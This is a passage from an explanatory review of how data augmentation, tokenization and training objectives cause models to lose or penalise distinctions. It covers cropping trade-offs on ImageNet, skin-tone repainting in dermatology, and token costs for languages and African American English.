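ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if the picture shows several things or two labels fit equally well. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) therefore remeasured the accuracy losses with corrected labels, which human annotators had checked and which allow more than one right answer. For each class, they compared the best accuracy at any crop setting with the accuracy at the 8% setting.

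With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy, but with the corrected labels only 37 did, and none lost more than 11. For the 50 classes that had lost most under the original labels, the average loss fell from 5 points to 1. The barn spider had been the most striking example in the earlier work, but with the corrected labels it was no longer an example, because the smallest crops gave the best accuracy on it.

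For the classes that lost most, the researchers looked at which wrong answers became more common as the crops got smaller. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable.

| Relation between the confused classes | Share of confusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Often in the same picture | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same thing | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
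| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake, because 87% of the pictures that fit one label also fit the other. The labels "wok" and "frying pan" seldom fit the same picture, so confusing them is a real mistake. Small crops make this mistake more likely by cutting away the parts that distinguish a wok from a frying pan.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain how cropping images of one class can lower accuracy on another. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car" in training. The network then starts labeling pictures of wheels "car", which lowers accuracy on wheels. Classes with few examples may be at more risk. ImageNet has fewer training pictures for 104 of its classes than for the rest, and 21% of those 104 classes were among the ones that lost the most accuracy.

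Both teams trained their networks with labels, but much pretraining uses none. Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off without labels in *Exploring self-supervised learning biases for microscopy image representation*. They trained small and mid-sized networks with several self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, and varied the cropping and recolouring. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on many individual classes changed more, sometimes in opposite directions. With one method, smaller crops made the network better at recognising caterpillars and worse at recognising crocodiles. The researchers suggest that a caterpillar looks much the same along its whole length, while a crop of a crocodile's tail could pass for a snake.

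### Attempts to reduce the losses

Balestriero and colleagues tried to fix this by not cropping pictures of the classes that lose from it, but accuracy on those classes fell just as fast as before. Kirichenko and colleagues' account of cars and wheels explains why. If crops of cars cause the confusion, leaving pictures of wheels uncropped doesn't help, and the crops of cars need to change instead.

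They therefore looked for classes, such as "car", that networks wrongly predicted more often as the crops got smaller, and used milder cropping for up to 50 of them. For each one, they chose the crop limit that gave the fewest missed examples and false alarms combined. The table compares the results for ResNet-50. "Affected" means the 50 classes that lost most from small crops.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
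|---|---|---|---|
| 8% limit for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| 60% limit for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for classes that lose | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder crops for 50 often wrongly named classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Milder cropping for every class raised accuracy by 5.2 points on the affected classes but lowered it by 2.5 points on the other 950. The targeted version achieved nearly half of that gain while lowering average accuracy by only about 0.1 points. On a small vision transformer, a version that changed only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. Developers can therefore avoid part of the trade-off with almost no loss of average accuracy, but only if they check for it.

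*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2023) studies Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels. On CIFAR-100, Mixup raised one network's average accuracy from 78.9% to 80.4%, but 24 of the 100 classes got worse, with dolphins losing 6.7 points. Leaving about 40% of the examples unmixed raised average accuracy slightly further, to 80.7%, and reduced the number of classes that lost to 18 and their average loss from 2.2 points to 1.5. Each class has only 100 test pictures, so a loss of 1.5 points amounts to one or two pictures.

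Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, kept the augmentations but changed the training objective. Their method, CLAM, treats training as a game in which one player gives more weight to the classes with the lowest accuracy and the other adjusts the network to raise the weighted average. If the first player can put all the weight on the worst class, accuracy on the others falls, a different class becomes the worst, and training never converges. CLAM therefore gives every class some weight. On six image datasets, it made accuracy more even across classes with little effect on the average. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that augmentation is only one cause of the unevenness, which is consistent with the results for weight decay.

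CLAM and the targeted cropping both need a list of classes and labels for the pictures. A developer who pretrains a foundation model on unlabelled pictures has neither. They could test the finished model on many tasks, but would discover losses only on the classes those tasks include.

### Tissue images

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue, usually purple and pink, and examine them under a microscope. The colours vary between laboratories, so a model should ignore some colour differences, but the standard augmentations can produce colours that no real slide has. Kang, Song and colleagues tested alternatives in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets* (2022). They pretrained ResNet-50 on unlabelled tissue pictures, then fine-tuned it to outline cell nuclei and name their types. Some versions used stain augmentation, which changes a picture's colours within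 the range found on real slides. All the versions below also used flips and random greyscale. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Stain augmentation | Colour jitter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | 51.07 |
| Yes | None | 50.99 |
| Yes | Weak | 51.61 |
| Yes | Strong | 50.51 |

Adding strong jitter to stain augmentation lowered the score, while adding weak jitter raised it. But strong jitter without stain augmentation did about as well as stain augmentation without jitter, so the harm seems to come from combining the two. The differences are also only about one point or less, on a collection of only 41 large pictures. Greyscale also helped slightly, even though a grey slide is no more realistic than a strongly jittered one. This fits the idea that augmentation can help by hiding an easy clue, even if the result looks unnatural.

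The best augmentations also vary between tissues. Stacke, Unger and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications*, pretrained SimCLR on two collections. One task was to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and the other was to tell five types of skin tissue apart. They began with flips, rotation, colour jitter and very mild cropping, which gave 81.75% on the breast cancer task and 68.3% on skin. The table shows how many points each addition gained.

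| Added alteration | Breast cancer | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger cropping | +3.94 | +0.64 |
| Stronger cropping and blur, as in SimCLR | +0.20 | +1.25 |
| Warping the picture and shuffling its parts | +1.60 | +3.79 |

The addition that helped most on each collection helped much less on the other, and SimCLR's own recipe performed well below the best on both. The researchers pretrained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The collections differ in both task and tissue, and either difference could explain why they need different augmentations. Stacke and colleagues point out that a model that detects tumours in purple and pink slides may benefit from ignoring colour, but a model that scores slides stained to reveal a particular protein may need it.

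Given these results, a hospital cannot assume that augmentations chosen for everyday photographs, or even for another tissue, will suit its own slides. Neither team compared groups of patients, so the results don't show whether any group gets worse diagnoses.

### Faces

There is much less evidence that augmentation harms groups of people than that it lowers accuracy on some object classes. Only one of these studies changes the augmentation and measures the effect on different groups of people. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify faces as male or female and compared its accuracy on white and Black people. They had labelled photographs from UTKFace and wanted the network to work on another collection, FairFace, without using its gender labels.

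Their method is semi-supervised, meaning it trains on both labelled and unlabelled photographs. The network learns from the labelled faces, with a penalty if its representation reveals race. It also predicts gender in the unlabelled photographs, and when it is confident, training pushes it to give the same answer for an altered copy. The method balances this part of the training across the four combinations of gender and race, so that the network does not learn mostly from the groups it already classifies easily.

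The main measure is the equalized odds gap, which is the difference between the network's accuracy on white faces and on Black faces, calculated separately for men and women and then averaged. For example, if the network correctly classifies 90% of white men, 80% of Black men, 85% of white women and 81% of Black women, the gap is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points.

An and colleagues tried 14 transformations one at a time, with three runs of each. The table gives some of the results on FairFace.

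| Transformation | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training on unlabelled pictures | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| Identity (no added alteration) | 81.6% | 7.3 |
| Solarize | 80.4% | 8.8 |
| Contrast | 79.4% | 8.4 |
| Colour | 81.3% | 8.2 |
| Brightness | 82.2% | 6.4 |
| Horizontal shear (slanting the picture) | 82.5% | 3.7 |
| The 11 that the researchers kept | 85.5% | 5.7 |

Solarize, contrast and colour gave the three largest gaps of the 14. Whether they raised unfairness depends on the comparison, because all three gave a smaller gap than a network that did not train on unlabelled pictures, but a larger one than a network that trained on them with the identity transformation. The second comparison is the better test of the alterations themselves, and there the gap was about 0.9 to 1.5 points larger. This difference is small for an average of three runs, since the gap for the network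 with no unlabelled training had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

The researchers excluded these three transformations from their main experiments because the method assumes that an altered face still belongs to the same group. Changes to colour or contrast may alter a person's apparent race. If training lightens a Black woman's face and requires the network to give the same answer, the altered image no longer teaches the network about Black women specifically. An and colleagues stress that this makes the transformations unsuitable for their method and does not mean that they always cause unfairness.

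The explanation only partly fits the results. Changing brightness also alters how dark a face looks, yet the researchers kept that transformation, and its gap was smaller than that of the identity transformation. On UTKFace, the labelled dataset, the paper lists colour among the transformations that increased unfairness most, but it reports a gap of only 1.3 points for colour, compared with 2.4 for the network trained without unlabelled data.

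The network was VGG16, an older image classifier trained for a single task, not a foundation model. Developers do use solarization and changes of colour and contrast when they pretrain foundation models, so the result is a reason to test those models on different groups. We can't infer from it whether they would show the effect, or how large it would be.

The same experiments also contain evidence that learning from unlabelled pictures can make a model fairer, and An and colleagues cite earlier work that used unlabelled data for this purpose. With the 11 transformations they kept, the gap on FairFace fell from 9.8 points to 5.7 while accuracy rose by 11 points. However, much of the reduction in the gap came from balancing the groups. An ordinary version of the method without balancing raised accuracy almost as much but left the gap at 9.3 points. In a second experiment, which compared white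 and non-white people and used fewer labelled faces, balancing did not help by this measure. The gap was 7.0 points with the full method and 6.1 with a plain classifier.

Self-supervised pretraining also uses unlabelled pictures and altered copies, so it might narrow gaps between groups in a similar way. But An and colleagues' method requires the race of the person in every photograph, including the unlabelled ones, to balance the groups. Developers who pretrain on pictures from the web rarely have that information. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that pretraining can make a model fairer, or that augmentation in pretraining can make one less fair.

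### When should a model ignore skin tone?

Some researchers try to make models that diagnose skin cancer ignore skin tone. Most public image collections show mainly light skin, and a model may learn to use the tone of the healthy skin around a mole as a clue to the diagnosis. One remedy is to recolor that skin in other tones during training and leave the mole unchanged.

Wei and Chakraborti (2025), in *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning*, did this with a measure called the individual typology angle:

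angle = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

L* is the lightness of the skin and b* is how yellow it is. Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an angle of 53°, which counts as light, or type II on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. If L* falls to 55, the angle falls to 18°, which is type IV. The program repaints the surrounding skin to bring its angle closer to a target in the type IV range.

The repainting changed the mix of skin tones less than this suggests. The number of type II pictures fell from 6,619 to 4,076 and type III rose from 3,388 to 5,831, but type IV rose only from 7 to 104. One likely reason is that the program takes only one step towards the target for each picture, to save time. Wei and Chakraborti report that their full method made the model fairer on several attributes without much loss of accuracy. But the method also removes parts of the network that respond strongly to attributes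 such as skin tone, so the result doesn't show what the repainting achieved by itself. The result is also weak evidence about patients with the darkest skin, because the paper lists no pictures of types V and VI, the two darkest, before or after the repainting.

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) repaints the skin around a mole using tones from the whole scale. To separate the mole from the skin, it finds which parts of the picture a classifier relies on and checks that the result stays stable under tiny changes. It then retrains the classifier on the repainted pictures to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other marks. The retrained classifier was as accurate as the original and made just over a quarter as many errors caused by the background.

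Random backgrounds helped about as much as realistic skin tones, so the benefit came mainly from breaking the link between background and diagnosis. The evidence about real patients with dark skin is limited, because that test set has only 100 pictures. The program's outlines of the moles are also rough. On average, the overlap between its outline and a dermatologist's was 42% of the total area the two covered, so the repainting must sometimes cover part of a mole or miss some of the skin.

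Attia and Mukherjee treat the tone of healthy skin as a nuisance that carries no diagnostic information. That is reasonable if the model is meant to judge a mole by its appearance. But Wei and Chakraborti note that skin cancer is more common in people with lighter skin, so a model that estimates a patient's overall risk could legitimately use skin tone.

Skin tone also matters when it changes how a disease looks. Attia and Mukherjee point out that inflammation, which is red on light skin, often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A model therefore needs the surrounding skin tone to interpret the colour of a patch. Ordinary colour jitter makes this harder because it recolours the patch and the surrounding skin together, which trains the model to discount redness.

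Repainting only the background could be worse. Attia and Mukherjee expect their method to extend to other conditions whose appearance changes with pigmentation. But if a program surrounds a red patch from a light-skinned patient with dark skin, the image may not resemble any real patient, and the model learns to detect inflammation on dark skin by red instead of purple, brown or grey. Repainted pictures are therefore a poor substitute for photographs of inflammation in patients with dark skin.

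## Which differences between texts does tokenization hide or penalise?

A tokenizer can completely remove a difference between texts before the model receives any input, whereas image augmentations mostly weaken differences. The tokenizer first normalises the text into a standard form, which can permanently erase differences, and then splits the result into tokens. Splitting usually loses nothing, but it turns some words into one token and others into several, which makes some ways of writing more expensive to process and harder for a model to learn.

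### Normalisation

The "uncased" version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts all text to lower case and strips the accents. This does little harm in English, apart from cases such as "Polish" and "polish" becoming the same word. Vietnamese uses accents to mark tone, so the loss is serious. The words má (mother), mà (but) and mạ (rice seedling) all become "ma", which is also the Vietnamese word for ghost. BERT receives the same input for all four words and can only infer from the context which one the writer meant.

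Some normalisation is harmless. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent é as one character or as an e followed by an accent. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) presents a tokenizer that converts the second form to the first. Both forms look the same to a reader, so the conversion removes only a difference in how the text is stored.

Stronger normalisation can help with one task and rule out another. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models with the same design and training texts but different tokenizers. They asked each model easy questions, then asked them again with the text altered, and measured what share of its accuracy the model lost. When the altered text contained decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average. The model with XGLM's tokenizer,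 which turns decorative characters into plain ones, lost only 11%. Because of this conversion, that model cannot write a circled letter or tell one from a plain letter.

A tokenizer whose vocabulary does not cover every character can also erase text, by replacing a whole stretch of it with a marker for "unknown". Altıntaş and colleagues show that multilingual BERT's tokenizer does this to the Turkish word ineğin ("the cow's") but splits the misspelling inekin into two ordinary pieces. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model built for Portuguese, replaces up to half of a text in non-Latin scripts with this marker. Many current tokenizers avoid this by falling back on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text.

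### How byte-pair encoding splits words

Most language models use a vocabulary of subwords, which are whole words or pieces of words. The most common way to build one is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

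Suppose the sample contains "building" six times, "build" four times, "sing" three times and "buildin'" once. The pairs b + u, u + i, i + l and l + d each occur 11 times, so we can join them from left to right.

| Step | Tokens joined | Occurrences | "building" | "buildin'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | b u i l d i n g | b u i l d i n ' |
| 1–4 | b + u, bu + i, bui + l, buil + d | 11 each | build i n g | build i n ' |
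| 5 | i + n | 10 | build in g | build in ' |
| 6 | in + g | 9 | build ing | build in ' |
| 7 | build + ing | 6 | building | build in ' |

If the vocabulary is full after seven steps, "building" is one token and "buildin'" is three. The difference depends only on how often each spelling occurs in the sample. If "buildin'" occurred six times and "building" once, "buildin'" would be one token after seven steps and "building" would be two, "buildin" and "g".

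Splitting "buildin'" into three tokens erases nothing, because the pieces together still spell the word. But a user who pays per token pays three times as much for it as for "building", and the model has fewer examples from which to learn what the pieces mean together. Encoding "building" as a single token has a drawback too, because the model receives one number instead of eight letters and has to learn from other text that the word ends in a g. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that models learn some of this spelling but still fall short on tasks that depend on characters.

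### Ignoring a spelling or noticing it

A model that looks for duplicate questions should ignore the difference between "building" and "buildin'", but one that checks whether two texts have the same author may need it. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, tested whether these two kinds of task favour different tokenizers.

They trained a small BERT model from scratch for each tokenizer setting, then fine-tuned it for several tasks. The tasks that need robustness included judging sentiment and spotting duplicate questions, each with the original texts, a version with simulated typos and a version with simulated dialect. The tasks that need sensitivity included verifying authorship and naming the mistakes in sentences by people learning English. The table shows some results for different vocabulary sizes. The scores for learners' mistakes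 are F1 scores, which penalise both missed mistakes and false alarms; the others are accuracies or similar measures.

| Vocabulary size | Robustness, original | Robustness, typos | Robustness, dialect | Authorship | Learners' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 14.1 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 21.7 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 23.6 |
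| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 22.8 |

The smallest vocabulary did best with typos and worst on every other measure. It splits most words into short pieces, so a wrong letter changes only a few of them. Average performance across tasks peaked at a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for robustness and 64,000 for sensitivity. The researchers suggest that the larger vocabulary has room for less common forms. "Jumper", the British word for a sweater, became a single token only at 64,000.

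In this table, typos lowered the score of the model with the smallest vocabulary by 6.9 points and that of the model with the largest by 14.0, while dialect lowered every model's score by between 1.8 and 2.0 points. How finely the tokenizer split words made almost no difference to the loss from dialect, although the dialect text came from a rule-based program and not from speakers.

The setting with the largest effect was the pre-tokenizer, a set of rules that cuts text into rough words before BPE starts. BPE cannot join tokens across these cuts. If a rule separates letters from digits, for example, "b4" (for "before") can never become a single token. Leaving out the pre-tokenizer lowered the average robustness score from 76.6 to 68.3. The best pre-tokenizer again depended on the task, but the differences were small. GPT-2's scored 76.6 on robustness and 63.2 on sensitivity, while Llama 3's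 scored 76.0 and 63.4.

The sample of text used to build the vocabulary mattered least, although choosing it looks most like a value judgment. A vocabulary built from biomedical abstracts split "queer" into three pieces, while those built from Wikipedia and Twitter kept it whole. Yet average scores for the three samples differed by only 0.1 points on robustness and 0.6 on sensitivity, where Twitter did best. The models were small (110 million parameters), and all were then trained on the same mixed collection of text. That training text may matter more than which words the vocabulary keeps whole.

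### What each language costs

BPE can make a whole language expensive in the same way as it makes "buildin'" expensive. Researchers measure this by splitting a text and its translation with the same tokenizer:

premium = tokens in the translation / tokens in the English version

A premium of 2 means the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English. Serval measured premiums for 124 translations of English news with the tokenizers of models widely used in 2026.

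| Language | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Mistral | OpenAI | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| French | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.56 |
| Hindi | 2.90 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 1.84 | 1.61 | 4.56 |
| Tahitian | 2.36 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 2.34 |
| Khmer | 6.46 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 14.32 | 3.24 | 6.27 |

For the median language, the premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Users who pay per token pay more for the same content, and they sooner reach the limit on how much text a model can take in. With these tokenizers, 128,000 tokens of French hold only as much content as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English.

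Developers can narrow the gaps. Câmara counted tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Hindi's premium fell from 5.4 with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer to 1.5 with its 2024 successor. Amharic's premium fell by a much smaller proportion, from 10.0 to 6.8.

A language's premium, which is a ratio to English, can fall either because its own text needs fewer tokens or because English text needs more. Serval built tokenizers from mixtures of French and English parliamentary text. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the premium for French from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to three quarters reduced the French token count by only 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%.

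Câmara's most surprising result is that Tucano's vocabulary, built from Portuguese, gave 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of the Global South a lower premium than any of six global tokenizers. But Portuguese itself had a premium of only 0.64 with Tucano, so English needed unusually many tokens. Part of the advantage for a language such as Guarani may therefore come from the extra tokens English needed.

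*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) compares about 7,000 tokenizers, each built for one of 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training data and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed many more tokens than others for the same content. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the gaps, as did allowing tokens to run across the spaces between words.

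There is less evidence about whether a high token count makes a model worse at a language. Serval cites Lundin and colleagues, who found that models were less accurate in African languages that need more tokens per word. But these languages may also have less training text, which could explain the lower accuracy even if the tokenizer had no effect.

### African American English

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) avoids some of these complications by comparing varieties of English, mainly African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). One collection pairs AAE tweets with versions that people rewrote in SAE. To check that the paired texts mean the same thing, Yang compared their representations in a model built to measure similarity of meaning. The pairs scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

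Across seven tokenizers, the AAE tweets took about 70 more tokens per thousand words than the SAE versions. The gap appeared with every tokenizer but is tiny compared with the gaps between languages. Yang also used texts that a rule-based program had converted from SAE into five dialects. The Appalachian, AAE and Chicano versions took more tokens than the originals, and the Indian and Singaporean versions took fewer. Yang points out that this order loosely follows the groups' average incomes, but five dialects are too few to establish a link, and some of the program's rules may simply make sentences shorter.

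The models also solved fewer problems written in AAE than in SAE. Yang gave eight language models 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, in both dialects, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was higher in SAE in all 16 comparisons, by between 1.5 and 5.7 points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE.

To test whether the splitting of words caused this accuracy gap, Yang cut the prompts into single characters, so that "building" and "buildin'" both took eight tokens. The test used nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and left their vocabularies and parameters unchanged. The gap should have shrunk if the usual splitting caused it, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no statistically significant change overall.

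The models' uncertainty about the next token did not change systematically either. Yang measured it as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its predictions over more possibilities. Entropy was higher for the AAE version in 93% of pairs with both ways of splitting the prompt into tokens. The entropy gap at the point where the model answered also persisted.

A probe could still identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state. Its accuracy was at least 99% with the usual tokens and between 86% and almost 100% with single characters, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two versions contain different words and spellings, which remain when the text is split into characters. They also don't show that the information about dialect causes the wrong answers.

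### Training signals and reward models

Yang then tested whether models would learn different things from each dialect. A text's gradient shows how training on it would change each of a model's parameters. If a model treated dialect as irrelevant, the AAE and SAE versions of one problem should have more similar gradients than two unrelated problems. Yang found that they had less similar gradients in nine pretrained models that had not yet gone through alignment training.

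| Texts compared | Average similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated SAE problems | 0.57 |
| An SAE problem and the same problem with 5% random characters inserted | 0.47 |
| An SAE problem and the same problem with 15% of its characters deleted | 0.36 |
| An SAE problem and the same problem in AAE | 0.35 |

By this measure, a change of dialect disrupted training about as much as deleting every seventh character. The models also predicted AAE less well: their loss was 0.56 higher per token on average, which corresponds to giving a typical token about 57% as much probability.

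The comparison with unrelated problems needs some caution because those problems came from the same benchmark and share its style, which may account for much of their similarity. Yang measured the gradients of finished models, which show how the models would respond to further training on AAE but not when the gap arose during pretraining.

The reward models that score answers in alignment training gave no consistent signal that would correct the gap. Yang gave ten of them each problem in both dialects, always with the right answer. Eight scored one dialect higher on average by a statistically significant margin, but which dialect varied. Taken together, the models favoured SAE for programming and AAE for logic and planning, and all the effects were small. The preference also changed with training. One reward model built on a pretrained Llama favoured SAE, while another from the same developer,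 built on the instruction-tuned version, favoured AAE.

Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to a question about what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that occurred only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". This tells us little about dialect, since "Calculate" is an odd answer in any dialect. But it shows that a reward model can score words from the dialect texts higher while scoring whole problems in dialect lower, so developers could not find a bias against AAE by checking a list of words. These results also do not measure the prejudice against AAE speakers that can remain after alignment training.

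The best evidence that splitting is not the main cause is that random typos also break up familiar words but lowered accuracy less. Putting the problems in AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while typos, odd capitals and translation lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. The final-layer representations of the AAE versions were still very similar to those of the SAE originals, which is another case where a high similarity score did not mean that a model treated two inputs alike.

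### What the character test cannot show

Yang concludes that the gap builds up at every stage of development and that the tokenizer is not the only cause. The character test supports this for the splitting of the prompt, but it does not rule out effects the tokenizer had during training. If subword splitting left a model with a good grasp of "building" and a poor one of "buildin'", the damage would be in the model's parameters, and splitting a later prompt into characters would not repair it. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when in training the gap arises.

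A stronger test would be to train models from scratch with different tokenizers. The 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues come close to this, because one of them uses ByT5's tokenizer, which makes every byte a token. The researchers put their easy questions into regional dialects of three languages and measured what share of its accuracy each model lost.

| Model | Farsi dialects | Turkish dialects | Italian dialects |
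|---|---|---|---|
| Byte tokenizer (ByT5) | 29% | 15% | 15% |
| Average of all 14 | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Smallest loss | 22% | 4% | −2% (a gain) |
| Largest loss | 37% | 31% | 23% |

Training on bytes did not reduce the loss. The wide range is only weak evidence that some tokenizers handle dialect better than others, because a different one did best in each language and, with only 40 basic questions per language, chance may explain much of the variation. The byte model was also at a disadvantage because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, which gave it 100 gigabytes of text and the others between 216 and 477.

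Although the results are not about AAE, they agree with those of Wegmann and colleagues, who found that finer splitting helped with typos but not with dialect. Dialects differ in more than spelling. In AAE, "he be working" means that he works regularly, and a tokenizer can easily keep all three words whole because they are common in English. A model that misreads the sentence has probably seen too few examples of the grammar, and no tokenizer can supply those examples.

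### Models that work with bytes or characters

Reading text as bytes helps more when the problem is in the characters themselves. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares a character-level model with three subword models at judging how similar two sentences are. With random errors in the text, the character-level model kept 70% of its performance, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. When the researchers dropped whole words instead, all four models held up about equally well.

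Fine-tuning cannot always make up for a subword vocabulary. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tests a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on text with a space between every two characters. Ten rounds of training on altered text left its score at 46.6. A byte-level model made from the same Llama improved from 48.8 to 56.1 with the same training. The tokenizer had kept every character, but the subword model did not learn to use them.

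Developers can also replace the tokenizer of a finished model if they have its parameters and enough compute for some more training. Minixhofer and colleagues converted existing subword models to process bytes, using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The converted models came close to the originals on standard tests and did much better on questions about characters. However, the conversion does not by itself supply more text in a neglected dialect.

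Using bytes also has disadvantages, which help explain why all leading language models still used subwords, as Minixhofer and colleagues noted in December 2025. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a byte model and a BPE model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. After the same fine-tuning, the byte model scored 53.7% on a test of manipulating characters, and the BPE model scored 40.0%. On a test of factual knowledge, the BPE model scored 16.5% and the byte model 7.0%. The BPE model also predicted new text better, by 4.9% on ordinary text and 9.3% on computer code. The researchers trained each model only once and did not test dialect.

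The lead in prediction is hard to interpret, because the usual measure, bits per byte, is not neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂(vocabulary size)

Before any training, a byte model would score 8 bits per byte, because it has 256 possible tokens and each covers one byte. The BPE model in the comparison would score about 3.8, because it has 8,000 tokens that average about 3.4 bytes each. Lower is better, so the BPE model starts far ahead. Training removes much of this advantage, but the final scores don't show how much remains. The tests of characters and facts do not have this problem.

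Byte tokenization also favours some languages over others. UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and up to four for other characters. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains that the same content therefore takes up more of a model's training budget in some scripts than in others. Altıntaş and colleagues found that Farsi took 1.72 times as many tokens as English with the byte tokenizer but only 1.21 times as many with XGLM's subword tokenizer.

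Some newer models group bytes into longer patches to save computation, but they can still treat languages unequally. *The Right Byte First* (2026) cites a comparison of Southeast Asian languages in which one such model divided the same content into more patches in some languages than in others. Developers could instead change how text becomes bytes. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) compares 16 encodings on Chinese, Korean, Georgian and Tamil. The effects differed between the languages, which the researchers attribute to how much each script packs into a single character.

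## What do training objectives and data selection treat as the same?

A training objective is the score that training improves, and a model tends to keep a difference between inputs only if doing so improves the score. Two models trained on the same pictures or texts can therefore ignore different things if their objectives differ. Developers also choose which examples to leave out, and often use an older model to decide which pictures are near-duplicates and which captions are too poor to keep.

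### What each objective rewards

| What the model must do | Differences that help | Differences it can ignore at little cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in hidden parts of a picture | Those that change many pixels | Small ones, such as a hairline crack |
| Match two altered copies of a picture | Those that survive the alterations and set the picture apart from others | Those that the alterations change |
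| Match a picture to its caption | Those that captions mention | Those that captions leave out |
| Predict the next token of a text | Those that change what is likely to come next | Those that leave the next words equally likely |

When a model fills in hidden parts of a picture, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. If a hairline crack in a cup covers 50 of a picture's 50,000 pixels, a model that ignores the crack gets about 0.1% of the pixels wrong, far fewer than a model that ignores the colour of the wall behind the cup. The number of pixels a feature covers matters much less when a model instead matches two altered copies of the same picture.

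A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A text that contains "buildin'" is more likely to contain other African American English spellings later, so a model that detects the dialect predicts better. The objective rewards detecting the dialect even if users want the same answer to a mathematics problem in either dialect. This fits Yang's finding that a probe could almost always identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state.

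Next-token prediction also teaches a model what people write about, which can differ from what usually happens. Linguists call this difference reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", because nobody needs to point out that people breathe.

### Filling in pixels or matching copies

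In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically what the first two objectives keep. "Joint embedding" is their name for matching altered copies. They assume that every picture has important and irrelevant features, and that the encoder is linear and has room for only as many features as there are important ones. The augmentation adds random noise to the irrelevant features, and they ask how much noise it must add before training removes those features from the representation.

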